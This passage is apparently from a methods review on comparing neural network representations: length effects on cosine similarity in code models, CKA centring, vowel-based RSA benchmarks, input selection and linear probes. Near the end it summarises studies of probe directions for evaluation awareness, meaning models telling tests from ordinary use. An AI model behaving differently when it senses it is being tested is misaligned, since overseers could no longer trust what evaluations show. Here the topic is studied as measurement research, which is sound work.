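Length accounted for nearly all of the explained variation in cosine similarity, and the other two properties added at most 0.01 to R². In Mistral-7B, the length ratio also explained 23 per cent of the variation in cosine similarity between English and French sentences and 33 per cent between English and German, but less than 1 per cent of the variation in CKA. Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python looked like a hub because its code is compact, and that this impression disappears with a measure that ignores length.

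### Testing the length argument

The regressions are good evidence that length and mean-pooled cosine are correlated in real code. The rest of the argument is weaker. Mitra and Kumar write that Python's compact code inflates its similarity to other languages, but their formula implies the opposite, because shorter texts have lower cosines under it. If a Python solution has 30 tokens and the others have 100, the formula gives a similarity of 0.55 between Python and another language and 0.71 between the others, so Python's proximity is −0.16. If the Python solution has 90 tokens, its proximity is −0.01.

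Proximity therefore rises with the length ratio, as in the regressions, but never becomes positive. If Python looked like a hub under mean-pooled cosine, it did so despite this penalty, and correcting for length would make it look more central.

The change of sign under CKA also doesn't show whether Python is a hub. Mitra and Kumar standardised all variables before the regression, which removes the average proximity. The coefficient of −0.37 means that Python's proximity falls as the lengths become more equal, but it doesn't show whether that proximity is above or below zero on average, which distinguishes a hub from an outlier. The average CKA scores they report can't show this either, because they cover only pairs that include Python.

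The test with random vectors has a similar problem with direction. As printed, the first text has 100 tokens and the second has 100/r, with r between 0.3 and 1, so the second has up to 333 tokens. The cosine given by the formula then rises from 0.71 to 0.79 as the lengths move apart. Multiplying by r instead of dividing would give the relation the paper describes, so the division may just be a misprint.

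Mitra and Kumar also state that the effect grows with anisotropy, and they identify anisotropy with ρ. But ρ is the noise divided by the shared part, so it falls as anisotropy rises. The formula gives these values, where the first column is the cosine of two single tokens:

| Cosine of unrelated tokens | ρ | 100 and 100 tokens | 100 and 30 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.011 |
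| 0.1 | 9 | 0.917 | 0.840 | 0.077 |
| 0.024 | 41 | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.162 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.039 |

The length effect is largest when anisotropy is low but not negligible, as in the example with ‖μ‖ = 10. At a token cosine of 0.5, which Mitra and Kumar themselves call common in modern models, the effect is 0.011. That could explain most of the variation among scores that all lie between 0.97 and 0.99, but it is still a small difference in similarity.

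The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful, because tokens from one program share its subject, and that shared content does not average out as the program gets longer.

The case for CKA as the remedy has further gaps. CKA is unchanged only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, so Mitra and Kumar are wrong that it is unchanged by every invertible linear map. They also say that this invariance covers a shift along μ, but a shift is not a linear map. Shifts are removed by centring, which their printed formula for CKA omits. Without centring, the shared vector adds the same large number to every cell of both tables of inner products, and two unrelated texts score almost 1. This matters because they take average CKA scores of 0.9997 in Mistral-7B as proof that English converges with French and German.

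Even with centring, a high CKA score would mean little for short texts. The study compared two programs or sentences by matching tokens with the same spelling, and it accepted pairs of texts with as few as three matched tokens. With only three, Shi and colleagues' formula for random pairings gives a chance-level CKA of at least 0.5.

The RV coefficient equals linear CKA when both are computed on the same centred matrices, yet the two have regression coefficients of opposite sign in the table. The calculations must differ in some step that the paper does not describe, perhaps the centring or the matching of tokens. The sign reversal may come from that step rather than from the choice of measure. A more direct test would keep the mean-pooled cosine and make the texts equally long, as Mitra and Kumar recommend.

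### Code models with centring and matched lengths

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, came closer to such a test. They also describe the earlier literature differently from Mitra and Kumar, who cite Kargaran and colleagues (2025) for the claim that code models route through Python. According to Diera and colleagues, that study found that C# aligned best with other programming languages and Python least. They add that the 2024 study of English in Llama-2 by Wendler and colleagues decoded middle-layer vectors into words. An argument about mean-pooled cosine similarity would not affect that evidence.

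The researchers ran StarEncoder, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 7,735 accepted solutions to competition problems in eleven programming languages, and on the problem descriptions in English. The average cosine between randomly chosen texts was at least 0.74 in every layer of every model, so they centred all vectors. Average solution length ranged from about 280 characters for Python to 1,700 for Rust, so they kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters. This reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest language averages from 6.1 to 1.6.

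Centring alone would not have removed the effect of length. It removes μ, but related texts still share some content, which takes the place of μ in the length formula. Longer texts have less noise relative to this shared content, so their cosine is still higher.

Before length matching, a language's similarity to English closely tracked the length of its programs, with rank correlations of up to 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen. For similarity between programming languages, the correlation was only 0.24 to 0.49. Token noise cannot explain this second correlation, because Diera and colleagues compared each language's average vector, which covers at least 369 programs. With so many tokens in each average, the formula gives cosines above 0.99 in every case. Something else associated with length must explain the correlation, perhaps the style of the languages themselves. If so, matching lengths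 may also remove part of a genuine difference.

After both corrections, Python and Ruby pointed in similar directions in all three models, and C and C++ did so in two. No language was close to all the others. But centring would have ruled out such a language in any case. The centred averages c of the languages, weighted by their numbers of programs n, add up to zero. Taking the inner product of this sum with Python's average gives

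Σ nₖ (cₖ · c_Python) over the other languages = −n_Python ‖c_Python‖²

The right-hand side is negative, so Python, like every other language, must have a negative cosine with at least one other language. A language in the middle of the others would have a centred average near zero, so the direction of that average would be uninformative. Such a language could be identified from straight-line distances between the averages, but not from cosines between the centred averages.

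A retrieval test without this flaw gives better evidence. For each candidate language, Diera and colleagues used Procrustes to rotate the vectors of two other languages into the candidate's space. They then tested how well a program in one of those languages could be used to find the solution to the same problem in the other, among 100 options. They repeated the test starting from English descriptions. The table gives the average rank of six of the eleven candidates, where lower is better.

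| Intermediate language | Code to code | English to code |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 4.36 | 4.84 |
| C++ | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| JavaScript | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Ruby | 4.55 | 2.43 |
| Python | 5.90 | 3.23 |
| Rust | 6.97 | 8.09 |

Python ranked tenth of eleven in comparisons between programming languages but second in comparisons from English. The researchers reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions before fitting the rotations, and the number of dimensions changed which language ranked first between programming languages. Ruby led with 96 or fewer and PHP with 106 or more. From English, Ruby and Python took the first two places at all eight settings. The differences in actual retrieval performance between programming languages were also small. PHP averaged 0.208 and Python 0.197, on a scale where 1 means that the right program always comes first.

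The direct comparison with English agrees. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to the English descriptions in all three models, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away. Java shares the most words with the descriptions, so shared vocabulary does not explain this order. However, the order holds only for programs of similar length, and the length-matched sample is not typical of each language. It contains 38 per cent of the Python solutions, mostly the longer ones, and about 23 per cent of the Rust solutions, the shortest ones.

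Diera and colleagues conclude that Python has a special relation to English but is not the centre of the programming languages. They do not claim that the models pass through Python or Ruby when turning a description into code, because the rotations into those languages' spaces were part of the test, not the models. They suggest testing this by replacing a model's internal vectors while it runs and checking whether its output changes.

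## Which inputs and categories are compared

Matching the code samples for length changed which programs stood for each language, even before any similarity score was computed. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much such choices matter. They chose vowels as their subject because researchers know, independently of any model, how the vowel categories should be arranged.

### Vowels as a reference

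The vocal tract amplifies some frequencies, called formants, more than others. The lowest formant, F1, depends mainly on how high the tongue is, and the second, F2, on how far back it is. Phoneticians have documented since the 1950s that vowels plotted by F1 and F2 fill a roughly triangular area, with the vowels of "see", "father" and "boot" near the corners. An analyst can rank the distances between vowels on this plot and check whether the distances between a speech model's representations of those vowels follow the same order.

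The recordings are of people reading aloud in 15 languages, from Spanish with 5 vowel categories to English with 28. An alignment program located each vowel, and standard signal processing estimated its F1 and F2. Khaous and Wisniewski converted these to a perceptual frequency scale, standardised them within each language and took the median for each category. They averaged the model's vectors within each vowel and then over all examples of a category. They measured similarity with RSA, using cosine distance between the model's vectors, straight-line distance on the vowel plane and Spearman's correlation between the two lists of distances.

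The alignment program is a trained model, but not one of those being compared, so every representation is subject to the same alignment errors. These shared errors can still affect some representations more than others, which follows from the paper's distinction between common and differential effects. The vowel plane is one measurable property of the sound, not a standard for what a speech model ought to encode, but it can be used to show that a claim such as "model A recovers the vowel arrangement better than model B" is wrong.

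### A scale with known points

An RSA score such as 0.87 is hard to interpret on its own, so Khaous and Wisniewski chose 27 representations that range from very poor to very good and also scored the reference itself. The table gives the median score over the 15 languages.

| What they scored | Median RSA |
|---|---|
| The reference against itself | 0.99997 |
| 8 pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.900 |
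| 3 sets of spectral features, computed by fixed formulas | 0.854 |
| 4 neural codecs (networks that compress audio) | 0.842 |
| F1 to F4 as a four-number vector | 0.757 |
| 9 untrained networks | 0.502 |
| 1 image model, given pictures of the sound at two frame rates | 0.330 |

Each effect is expressed as a percentage of the distance from the untrained networks to the reference, which is 0.498. Pre-trained models lead the spectral features by 0.047, or 9.4 per cent of that distance (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 21.4).

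A low score doesn't necessarily mean that information is missing. The vector in the fifth row contains F1 and F2, the formants that define the reference, yet it scores below codecs that weren't trained to find formants. This is probably because the vector also includes two other formants and because the pipeline compared vectors by cosine instead of straight-line distance.

Random error in the reference is small. Splitting the recordings in half and computing the vowel arrangement from each half gave an estimated reliability between 0.968 and 1.000 in every language. This check would miss any consistent error in the formant software's measurements, because both halves would contain it.

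### Which vowels, and how many

English has enough vowels to test the effect of which ones are chosen separately from the effect of how many. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of vowels at each of several sizes and computed the gap between HuBERT-large, a speech model trained on unlabelled audio, and one set of spectral features. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the gaps are normally distributed.

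| Vowels drawn from 28 | Average gap | Standard deviation across draws | Draws that would put the spectral features ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 1% |
| 28 | 0.059 | – | – |

Two analysts who each pick five vowels at random report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.0545 effect they are trying to measure. Using 28 vowels instead of 5 changes the average gap by only 0.005, less than its standard error.

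The number of vowels still matters to anyone who runs the analysis only once, because the spread across draws is six times as large with 5 vowels as with 20. Part of this difference is due to overlap, since any two sets of 20 vowels chosen from 28 share at least 12.

Small sets also make the similarity scores coarse. Five vowels give only ten distances to rank, and Spearman's correlation over m distances can change only in steps of 12/(m(m² − 1)). For ten distances the step is 0.012, so the pre-trained models' lead of 0.047 is less than four steps. In Spanish, four models have exactly the same score.

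A summary of the vowel set, such as how widely it covers the plane, is a poor substitute for the set itself, since four such statistics together explained only 10 per cent of the variation in the gap. Unrealistic selections were not the main cause of the variation. Keeping only the draws that were about as spread out as the vowels of real languages lowered the standard deviation at five vowels from 0.144 to 0.113, still twice the effect.

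### Merging categories

The 28 English categories come from the alignment program's list of sounds. Khaous and Wisniewski merged them into 12, following groups that phoneticians use to compare English accents. Specialists disagree about how many levels of vowel height to recognise and whether a diphthong, such as the vowel in "ride", is one category or two, so neither list is the correct one.

Merging raised the scores of weak representations most, with a rank correlation of −0.77 between a representation's quality and its gain. This is probably because merging removes pairs of vowels that lie close together, leaving mostly large distances that even a poor representation ranks correctly.

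Using 12 categories instead of 28 shrank a strong trained model's lead over its untrained counterparts. Spectral features lost ground, and the lead of that model's family over them grew by 0.041, although the interval for this change includes zero. An analyst who wanted to show that training helps would therefore prefer 28 categories, while 12 would better support the claim that learned features beat simple ones.

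Khaous and Wisniewski also argue that a hand-built inventory is unrepresentative of the ones an analyst could have built. Their 12-category list is at the 72nd percentile among random sets of 12 vowels, while four other languages, whose inventories changed without a hand-built list, are between the 38th and 47th. This is weak evidence, because more than a quarter of random sets are above the 72nd percentile and changing the distance convention alone moves the list by 19 percentile points.

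### Leaving out short vowels

Phoneticians often discard very short vowels, because a formant estimate from a few vibrations of the vocal folds is unreliable, but they have no agreed minimum duration. Khaous and Wisniewski raised the minimum from 0 to 100 milliseconds for eight of the representations. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, their lead over the trained model fell from 0.047 to 0.002. An analyst who applied no filter would report that the spectral features beat the trained model in Polish, while one who applied the strictest filter would report that the two are level.

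The difference in category mix between the vowels kept and the vowels discarded poorly predicted how far the filter moved models relative to one another. Across fifteen languages, the correlation was 0.12 (p = 0.68). A strong correlation could have helped spot a harmful filter without recomputing everything. The researchers had preregistered two predictions: that the difference in mix would predict the filter's effect, and that both would be largest in Russian, where unstressed vowels are heavily reduced. The filter did cut Russian most and change its mix most, but Russian ranked only fourth in the effect on the comparison.

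The check probably fails because it uses only the inputs, which are the same for both models. It can detect a large change in the inputs, but if that change affects both models equally, the gap between them stays the same.

Replacing the mean with the median lowered the spectral features' score more than the trained models', so the gap between them widened slightly. The researchers had also wrongly expected this change to help the spectral features, because the median ignores extreme values and the spectral features of a vowel category include more of them than the trained models' vectors do. It didn't help because the examples that the median discounts on the vowel plane are not the ones that lie far out among the spectral features.

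### Choosing each model's best layer

When only the best layer's score is reported, a speech model with 25 layers has 25 chances at a high score, while a set of spectral features has one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated by simulation that reporting each model's best layer adds 0.026 (5.2 per cent of the scale) to a trained model's lead, which is 46 per cent of the median lead of 0.056.

The paper is inconsistent about what happens without this advantage. According to the main text, none of 32 comparisons between a trained model and a baseline survives the change of rule. According to an appendix, no baseline challenges a trained speech model under either rule. Reading every model at the same relative depth reduced the average lead by 0.024 but left it positive, which fits the appendix better.

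They repeated the test on dSprites, a set of simple computer-generated images. The program that draws each image uses known values for properties such as shape and position, so the reference arrangement is exact.

| Representation | Best layer | Layer chosen by leave-one-out | Same relative depth for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
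| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.561 | 0.466 |
| DINOv2 | 0.629 | 0.530 | 0.448 |

ResNet-50 leads at its best layer, but raw pixels beat all three trained networks under the other two rules. Matching depth may also overcorrect. CLIP and DINOv2 do better at the layers chosen by leave-one-out selection than at the shared depth, so part of their drop at the shared depth probably comes from using an unsuitable layer.

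### Rankings of models and of languages

Many papers report which model ranks first and put less emphasis on the size of its lead. The next table shows how stable the ranking of representations in English is when the vowels or the measure change. The last column excludes the untrained networks and the image model.

| What changed | All 27 representations | 16 without these controls |
|---|---|---|
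| Which 20 vowels | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Which 14 vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| RSA or Procrustes | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Which 5 vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The paper's main claim, that what an analyst compares matters more than how they compare it, holds for the size of the gap, but holds for rankings only when there are very few categories. Changing which 14 vowels were in the set typically moved the gap by 10.7 per cent of the scale, while changing the inclusion filter, merging, the distance, the layer or the number of dimensions in Procrustes typically moved it by 4 to 9 per cent. With 14 or 20 vowels, switching from RSA to Procrustes changed the rankings more than switching vowels did.

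Rankings of languages were much less stable than rankings of models. The ranking of models before the duration filter correlated with the ranking after it at 0.92, but for languages ranked by the trained model's lead, the correlation was only 0.51. Changing the distance convention gave correlations of 0.93 for models and 0.43 for languages ranked by their typical score. The interval for the latter language correlation ran from −0.14 to 0.81, so with 15 languages, the data are compatible with anything from no agreement to strong agreement. The authors conclude that comparisons across languages are not settled in this setting.

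This is to be expected, because an analyst comparing two models can give both the same vowels, so much of a filter's effect is common to both. Spanish and English, however, have different vowels and different numbers of them, so a 100-millisecond cut-off removes different sounds from each. An auditor who reports that a multilingual model represents Polish worse than Thai has the same problem unless the inputs are equivalent in both languages.

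### Similarity across image datasets

Researchers have also tested whether two image models that look similar on one kind of picture look similar on another. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 models on 23 datasets. For each dataset, they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, then correlated the values between datasets.

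The average correlation between model similarities on different datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. A pair of models that is relatively similar on one dataset tends to be relatively similar on another, but similarities on one dataset explain only a little over half of the variation in similarities on another. Similarities measured on pictures of aircraft, retinas and tissue samples correlated least with those on the other datasets. Similarities were most consistent across datasets for models trained without labels or captions, and least consistent between models trained on captions and models trained on labels.

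In these results, as in the vowel study, scores change more than rankings do. Klabunde and colleagues similarly report in their survey that inputs from a different distribution significantly changed CKA and Procrustes scores, but that the new scores correlated with the old ones.

The relationship between similarity and accuracy can also depend on the dataset. Ciernik and colleagues found that on datasets of a single kind of object, such as flowers, dissimilar models nearly always differed in accuracy. On ImageNet, which contains varied everyday objects and animals, many pairs of models were dissimilar even though both were accurate.

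Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found a similar dependence on inputs when comparing language models with an image model. They used mutual k-NN to measure how closely 21 language models match the image model, always with 1,024 image–caption pairs because the number of pairs also affects the score. They then correlated this match with the language models' results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.26 with one set of captions, 0.46 with a second and 0.66 with a third, which consists of long descriptions written by people. Caption length doesn't explain the difference, because the third set still gave 0.59 with its captions cut to a tenth of their length. With only 21 models, however, the correlations are imprecise, and the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals for 0.26 (about −0.19 to 0.62) and 0.66 (about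 0.32 to 0.85) overlap.

### Only dogs

Varied pictures can make models look alike for a dull reason, which is that all of them can tell a dog from a car. Imagine two networks that separate the categories identically and agree on nothing else. Let b be the share of variance between categories, with effective dimension p_b, and let the remaining variance have effective dimension p_w. With many images, and with the two kinds of variation in separate directions,

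CKA ≈ (b²/p_b) / ( b²/p_b + (1 − b)²/p_w )

If half the variance lies between two categories and p_w is 50, CKA is 0.98, even though the networks disagree completely about how the pictures within each category relate. With ten evenly spread categories instead of two, CKA is 0.85. If the analyst shows the networks pictures from only one category, CKA is 0.

Entrants in a challenge run by Re-Align, a workshop at the 2026 ICLR conference, had to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would differ as much as possible, as measured by average CKA. The winning entry, described in *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* (2026), used only images of dogs and their wild relatives and lowered the average CKA to 0.446. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), by the same team, concludes that on varied images CKA measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation.

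The arithmetic supports that conclusion better than the contest does. The team searched 6,250 dog pictures for the 1,000 that lowered CKA most across 25 models. *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* (2026) reports a score of 0.455, almost as low, for a rival entry that also searched for pictures but did not restrict itself to one category. Without a score for randomly chosen dog pictures, nobody can tell how much the restriction contributed. The restriction also left some category structure, contrary to the team's claim, because the pictures cover 125 kinds of animal that ImageNet classifiers learn to tell apart.

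In the other half of the challenge, entrants had to find the 20 models that agree most, and the results show how much a score can change when the models stay the same. In *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* (2026), the winning set of small networks had an average CKA of 0.65 on the team's own 5,000 images and 0.76 on the organisers' hidden images. In the team's tests, a second set of models scored higher than the winning set at one image resolution (0.697 against 0.675) and lower at another (0.631 against 0.649).

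### Sentences matched for form or meaning

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested whether models agree only on broad differences between inputs. If so, similarity between models should fall sharply on sentences that differ only in detail. They used 16 models, from BERT to Llama and Mistral, and built five classes of sentence groups. Each class has 150 groups, and each group has one anchor sentence and 50 neighbours that share a particular property with it. They computed RSA among the 50 neighbours of each group, averaged it over groups and pairs of models, and compared the result with RSA across the anchors, which differ in every respect.

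| What the sentences in a group share | What varies | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (anchors) | Everything | 0.48 |
| Task or correct answer | Phrasing and framing | 0.52 |
| Meaning | Words and grammar | 0.50 |
| Surrounding context | The sentence within it | 0.46 |
| Relations described | The people and things named | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |

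Holding meaning fixed did not lower similarity between the models, which was about as high on fifty paraphrases of one statement as on unrelated statements. Only holding grammar fixed lowered it much, even though those sentences varied freely in topic. So the dog-breed argument does not carry over directly to text, and a narrower set of inputs need not give a lower score. Much of the similarity on ordinary sentences may come from their form, perhaps including their length and sentence type.

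Procrustes and linear predictivity also rank the grammatical class last, but they place the class with different people and things at or above the anchors instead of below them, so the order of the other classes is less certain. The procedure also shaped the sentences. One language model wrote them and another checked them. The grammatical class needed far more rewriting than the rest, with over 16,000 discarded sentences compared with 27 for the class with shared context. The researchers checked ten examples per class by hand.

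Wu and Khosla also gave models text without normal meaning. RSA was 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words and 0.31 for lists of invented words. An auditor who finds an RSA of 0.3 between two models on real text can't assume that the score reflects a shared understanding of the text, since models reach that level on invented words.

### Inputs that cannot show a difference

The choice of inputs can also hide the property in question. For example, in the compass-bearing networks that differ only in their starting angle, the responses to north and south have an inner product of 0 at every offset. An analyst who tested only those two bearings would therefore find the networks identical. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that a choice of inputs can also exaggerate such a difference.

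Wu and Khosla gave one model original sentences, such as "The president advised the doctor", and computed the other model's distances from the originals to altered versions, such as "The doctor advised the president". Reversing who did what hardly changed the RSA score, so a high score on these sentences is almost no evidence that two models represent the roles in an event alike. Changing "nobody" to "a person", however, lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18.

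In natural images, several properties tend to vary together. If objects with similar shapes also have similar textures, a network that uses only shape and one that uses only texture will rank the distances between objects in much the same order. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović et al., 2024) showed in simulations that such confounds easily produce high RSA scores between systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways.

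Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed statistically adjusting each network's similarity table for similarities among the raw inputs before applying CKA or RSA. This adjustment can remove only what the raw inputs show directly. Two pictures of dogs may have very different pixels, so most of the agreement about categories would remain. Dujmović and colleagues instead call for experiments that alter the images to separate the properties. Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, recommend using both natural and controlled inputs and testing on categories held out of the original comparison.

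### How far the vowel results reach

Khaous and Wisniewski acknowledge several limits to their evidence. The results on choosing and merging vowels come from English alone, the only language in the sample with 28 categories. They tested the filter on 8 of the 27 representations. In a second field, they tested only the effect of choosing the best layer. They did not vary how the models' vectors are normalised. The percentages therefore describe vowels in read speech, and an auditor of a language model has no grounds for applying them to that model.

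The results on grouping apply only to studies where a row of the representation matrix combines several inputs, as in comparisons of word types, emotions or languages. When every row is a single sentence or picture, researchers must still decide which inputs to include.

The argument that no property of a measure can correct a choice made before the matrix exists still applies. How much that choice matters in a large comparison depends on how the alternative sets differ. In the vowel study, the effect of random selection shrank quickly as the sets grew, and with thousands of sentences from one source it may be negligible. A larger sample would not remove the effect of taking the sentences from a different source, just as adding more aircraft to a sample does not make it resemble a sample of flowers.

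## Comparisons made with probes

A similarity score covers everything in two representations, so it seldom shows which property two models have in common. With a probe, the analyst first chooses a property to look for, such as whether a request is harmful. Analysts compare models with probes in three ways. First, they train one probe per model and compare accuracies, which shows how easily a simple classifier can extract the property from each model. Second, they compare the directions along which the probes separate the classes, which shows whether two models place the property in the same part of a shared space. Third, they train a probe in one setting and apply it unchanged in another, which shows whether the same boundary still separates the classes.

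### When accuracy, direction and transfer disagree

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate unsafe from safe requests in four base models, which are trained only to continue text. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from its base: a chat model and a distilled model, which was fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. The prompts came from XSTest, where safe requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" share alarming words with unsafe ones.

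In the successor models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

A linear probe computes w · x + b from a vector x, so moving x at right angles to w doesn't change the score. Suppose w points along the difference between the class averages, and that difference then turns by an angle θ. The gap between the averages along w is multiplied by cos θ, which is 0.82 for 35 degrees. If the scores are normally distributed and the averages start two standard deviations apart, AUC falls only from 0.92 to 0.88. A rotation of this size is therefore poor evidence that a probe has stopped working. The rotation was also not specific to safety, since 38 directions built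 from unrelated labels turned by similar amounts under distillation.

Directions can also stay nearly the same while their effect on the model changes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use, and followed it through the training stages of the Olmo 3 models. The direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the stages after the base model. But adding it to the activations changed the models' output more at each successive stage.

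An analyst can compare probe directions between a base model and its fine-tuned successors, which usually share a coordinate system, but not between separately trained models. The analyst can compare probe accuracies in both cases, but probes can be equally accurate on two models that encode the property in quite different ways.

### What the probe learns by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, now the standard way to check how much a flexible probe learns by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

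| Probe | ELMo layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The three probes on layer 1 are equally accurate, but the large network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. The table also shows that layer 1 is better by accuracy but layer 2 is better by selectivity, perhaps because a probe can recognise individual words more easily in layer 1. Accuracy and selectivity could also rank two models differently if individual words are easier to recognise in one model than in the other.

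Limiting a probe does not always make it more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, did little to make the larger probes more selective. Penalizing large weights helped at some settings. Training on fewer sentences helped for parts of speech, but for a task about sentence structure it mainly lowered accuracy on the real task.

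*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because real words can change category, as "love" does between noun and verb, while a control label never changes. The best model for a control task memorises each word's label, so the task may be a poor guide to how a probe handles language. The paper proposes control functions, which alter the representation instead of the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A complicated probe then worsens the score even if it makes few errors.

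*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method reads out a property by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5 per cent on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It argues that a representation can help with the control task even when the labels are random. Those labels depend on word identity, which a language model represents.

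### Regularisation, scaling and layer

Linear probes also have settings, such as the penalty λ that ridge regression, a common choice, places on large weights. Along a direction in which the activations have variance s, the penalty multiplies the probe's output by s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, this factor is 0.91 for a direction with variance 10 and 0.09 for one with variance 0.1. If the model encodes the property along the low-variance direction, chance correlations along the high-variance one can easily outweigh that signal in the probe's output.

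Analysts often standardise each unit before fitting, which changes these variances and the angles between directions. Suppose two units have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the class averages differ by (1, 10) in a base model and by (2, 10) in its successor. The angle between the two differences is 6 degrees on the raw activations and 18 degrees after standardising. Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations so that both directions were scaled the same way.

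The best layer for a probe is less stable than the probe's accuracy at that layer. Tsatsos chose the best layer eight times per model, each time leaving out a different group of prompts, and for Qwen2.5-14B the choice ranged from layer 27 to layer 45. A claim that two models represent a property at different depths therefore requires choosing the best layer more than once for each model.

### Which tokens the probe reads

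*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the pooling step on its own. The benchmark covers 19 pooling rules, 17 concepts such as academic tone and hedging, and three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of its 37,693 passages are 300 to 500 tokens long. The best rule, hierarchical pooling, which is window-based, had an average AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Switching from a difference of class averages to RepE to build the concept direction changed AUC by about 0.15.

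Agarwal concludes that the construction method matters more than pooling. This holds among sensible pooling rules, but 0.016 is the gap between the best rule and a common default, not the worst rule. One of the 19 rules uses the first token, which in these models has no access to the rest of the passage, and this rule predictably did badly. The paper describes its main score both as that of a trained logistic probe and as that of a difference of averages, so it is not quite clear which procedure produced the 0.016 gap.

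The average doesn't show how much results varied between concepts. Six concepts were easy under every rule, and several others were always near chance. On six of medium difficulty, hierarchical pooling beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Gains of at least 0.042 on six of the 17 concepts add at least 0.015 to the overall average, which is nearly the whole gap between the two rules, so the last token must have done about as well or better on average across the other eleven. The order of the rules hardly changed between layers, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

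Token position can also serve as a control. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed 25 models for whether a sentence is grammatical. Where the data marked the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, they also probed the token just before it. The sentence contains no error up to that point, so a probe that succeeds there must be using some other information. Probes at that position scored within about 3 percentage points of probes trained on shuffled labels. Li and Kim therefore counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled-label probes by at least 5 points. They also subtracted each token's average vector to keep the probe from relying on the token's identity.

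### The prompts that define the property

Studies of evaluation awareness usually compute a probe direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. The analyst is free to choose the wording of those prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, crossed six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use and used the same task text in all 36 combinations. Two directions built from the same framing but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings averaged 0.37.

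The framing also determined whether larger models looked more aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size was positive under 21 framings and negative under 15. Three framings that announced the test in the same way but described ordinary use differently gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Two published studies had reported opposite signs, and both values lie within the range Noël found.

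With four models, slopes of both signs would often appear by chance, as Noël acknowledges. Stronger evidence is that each framing's slope was reproducible on separate halves of the test items, with a reliability of 0.87 after correcting for the halves' smaller size. The answers are therefore stable but depend on the framing. Slopes of both signs also appeared in six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2.

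Noël then calculated how reliably a score ranks the models:

reliability = V_model / ( V_model + V_framing/k + V_item/m + V_rest/(km) )

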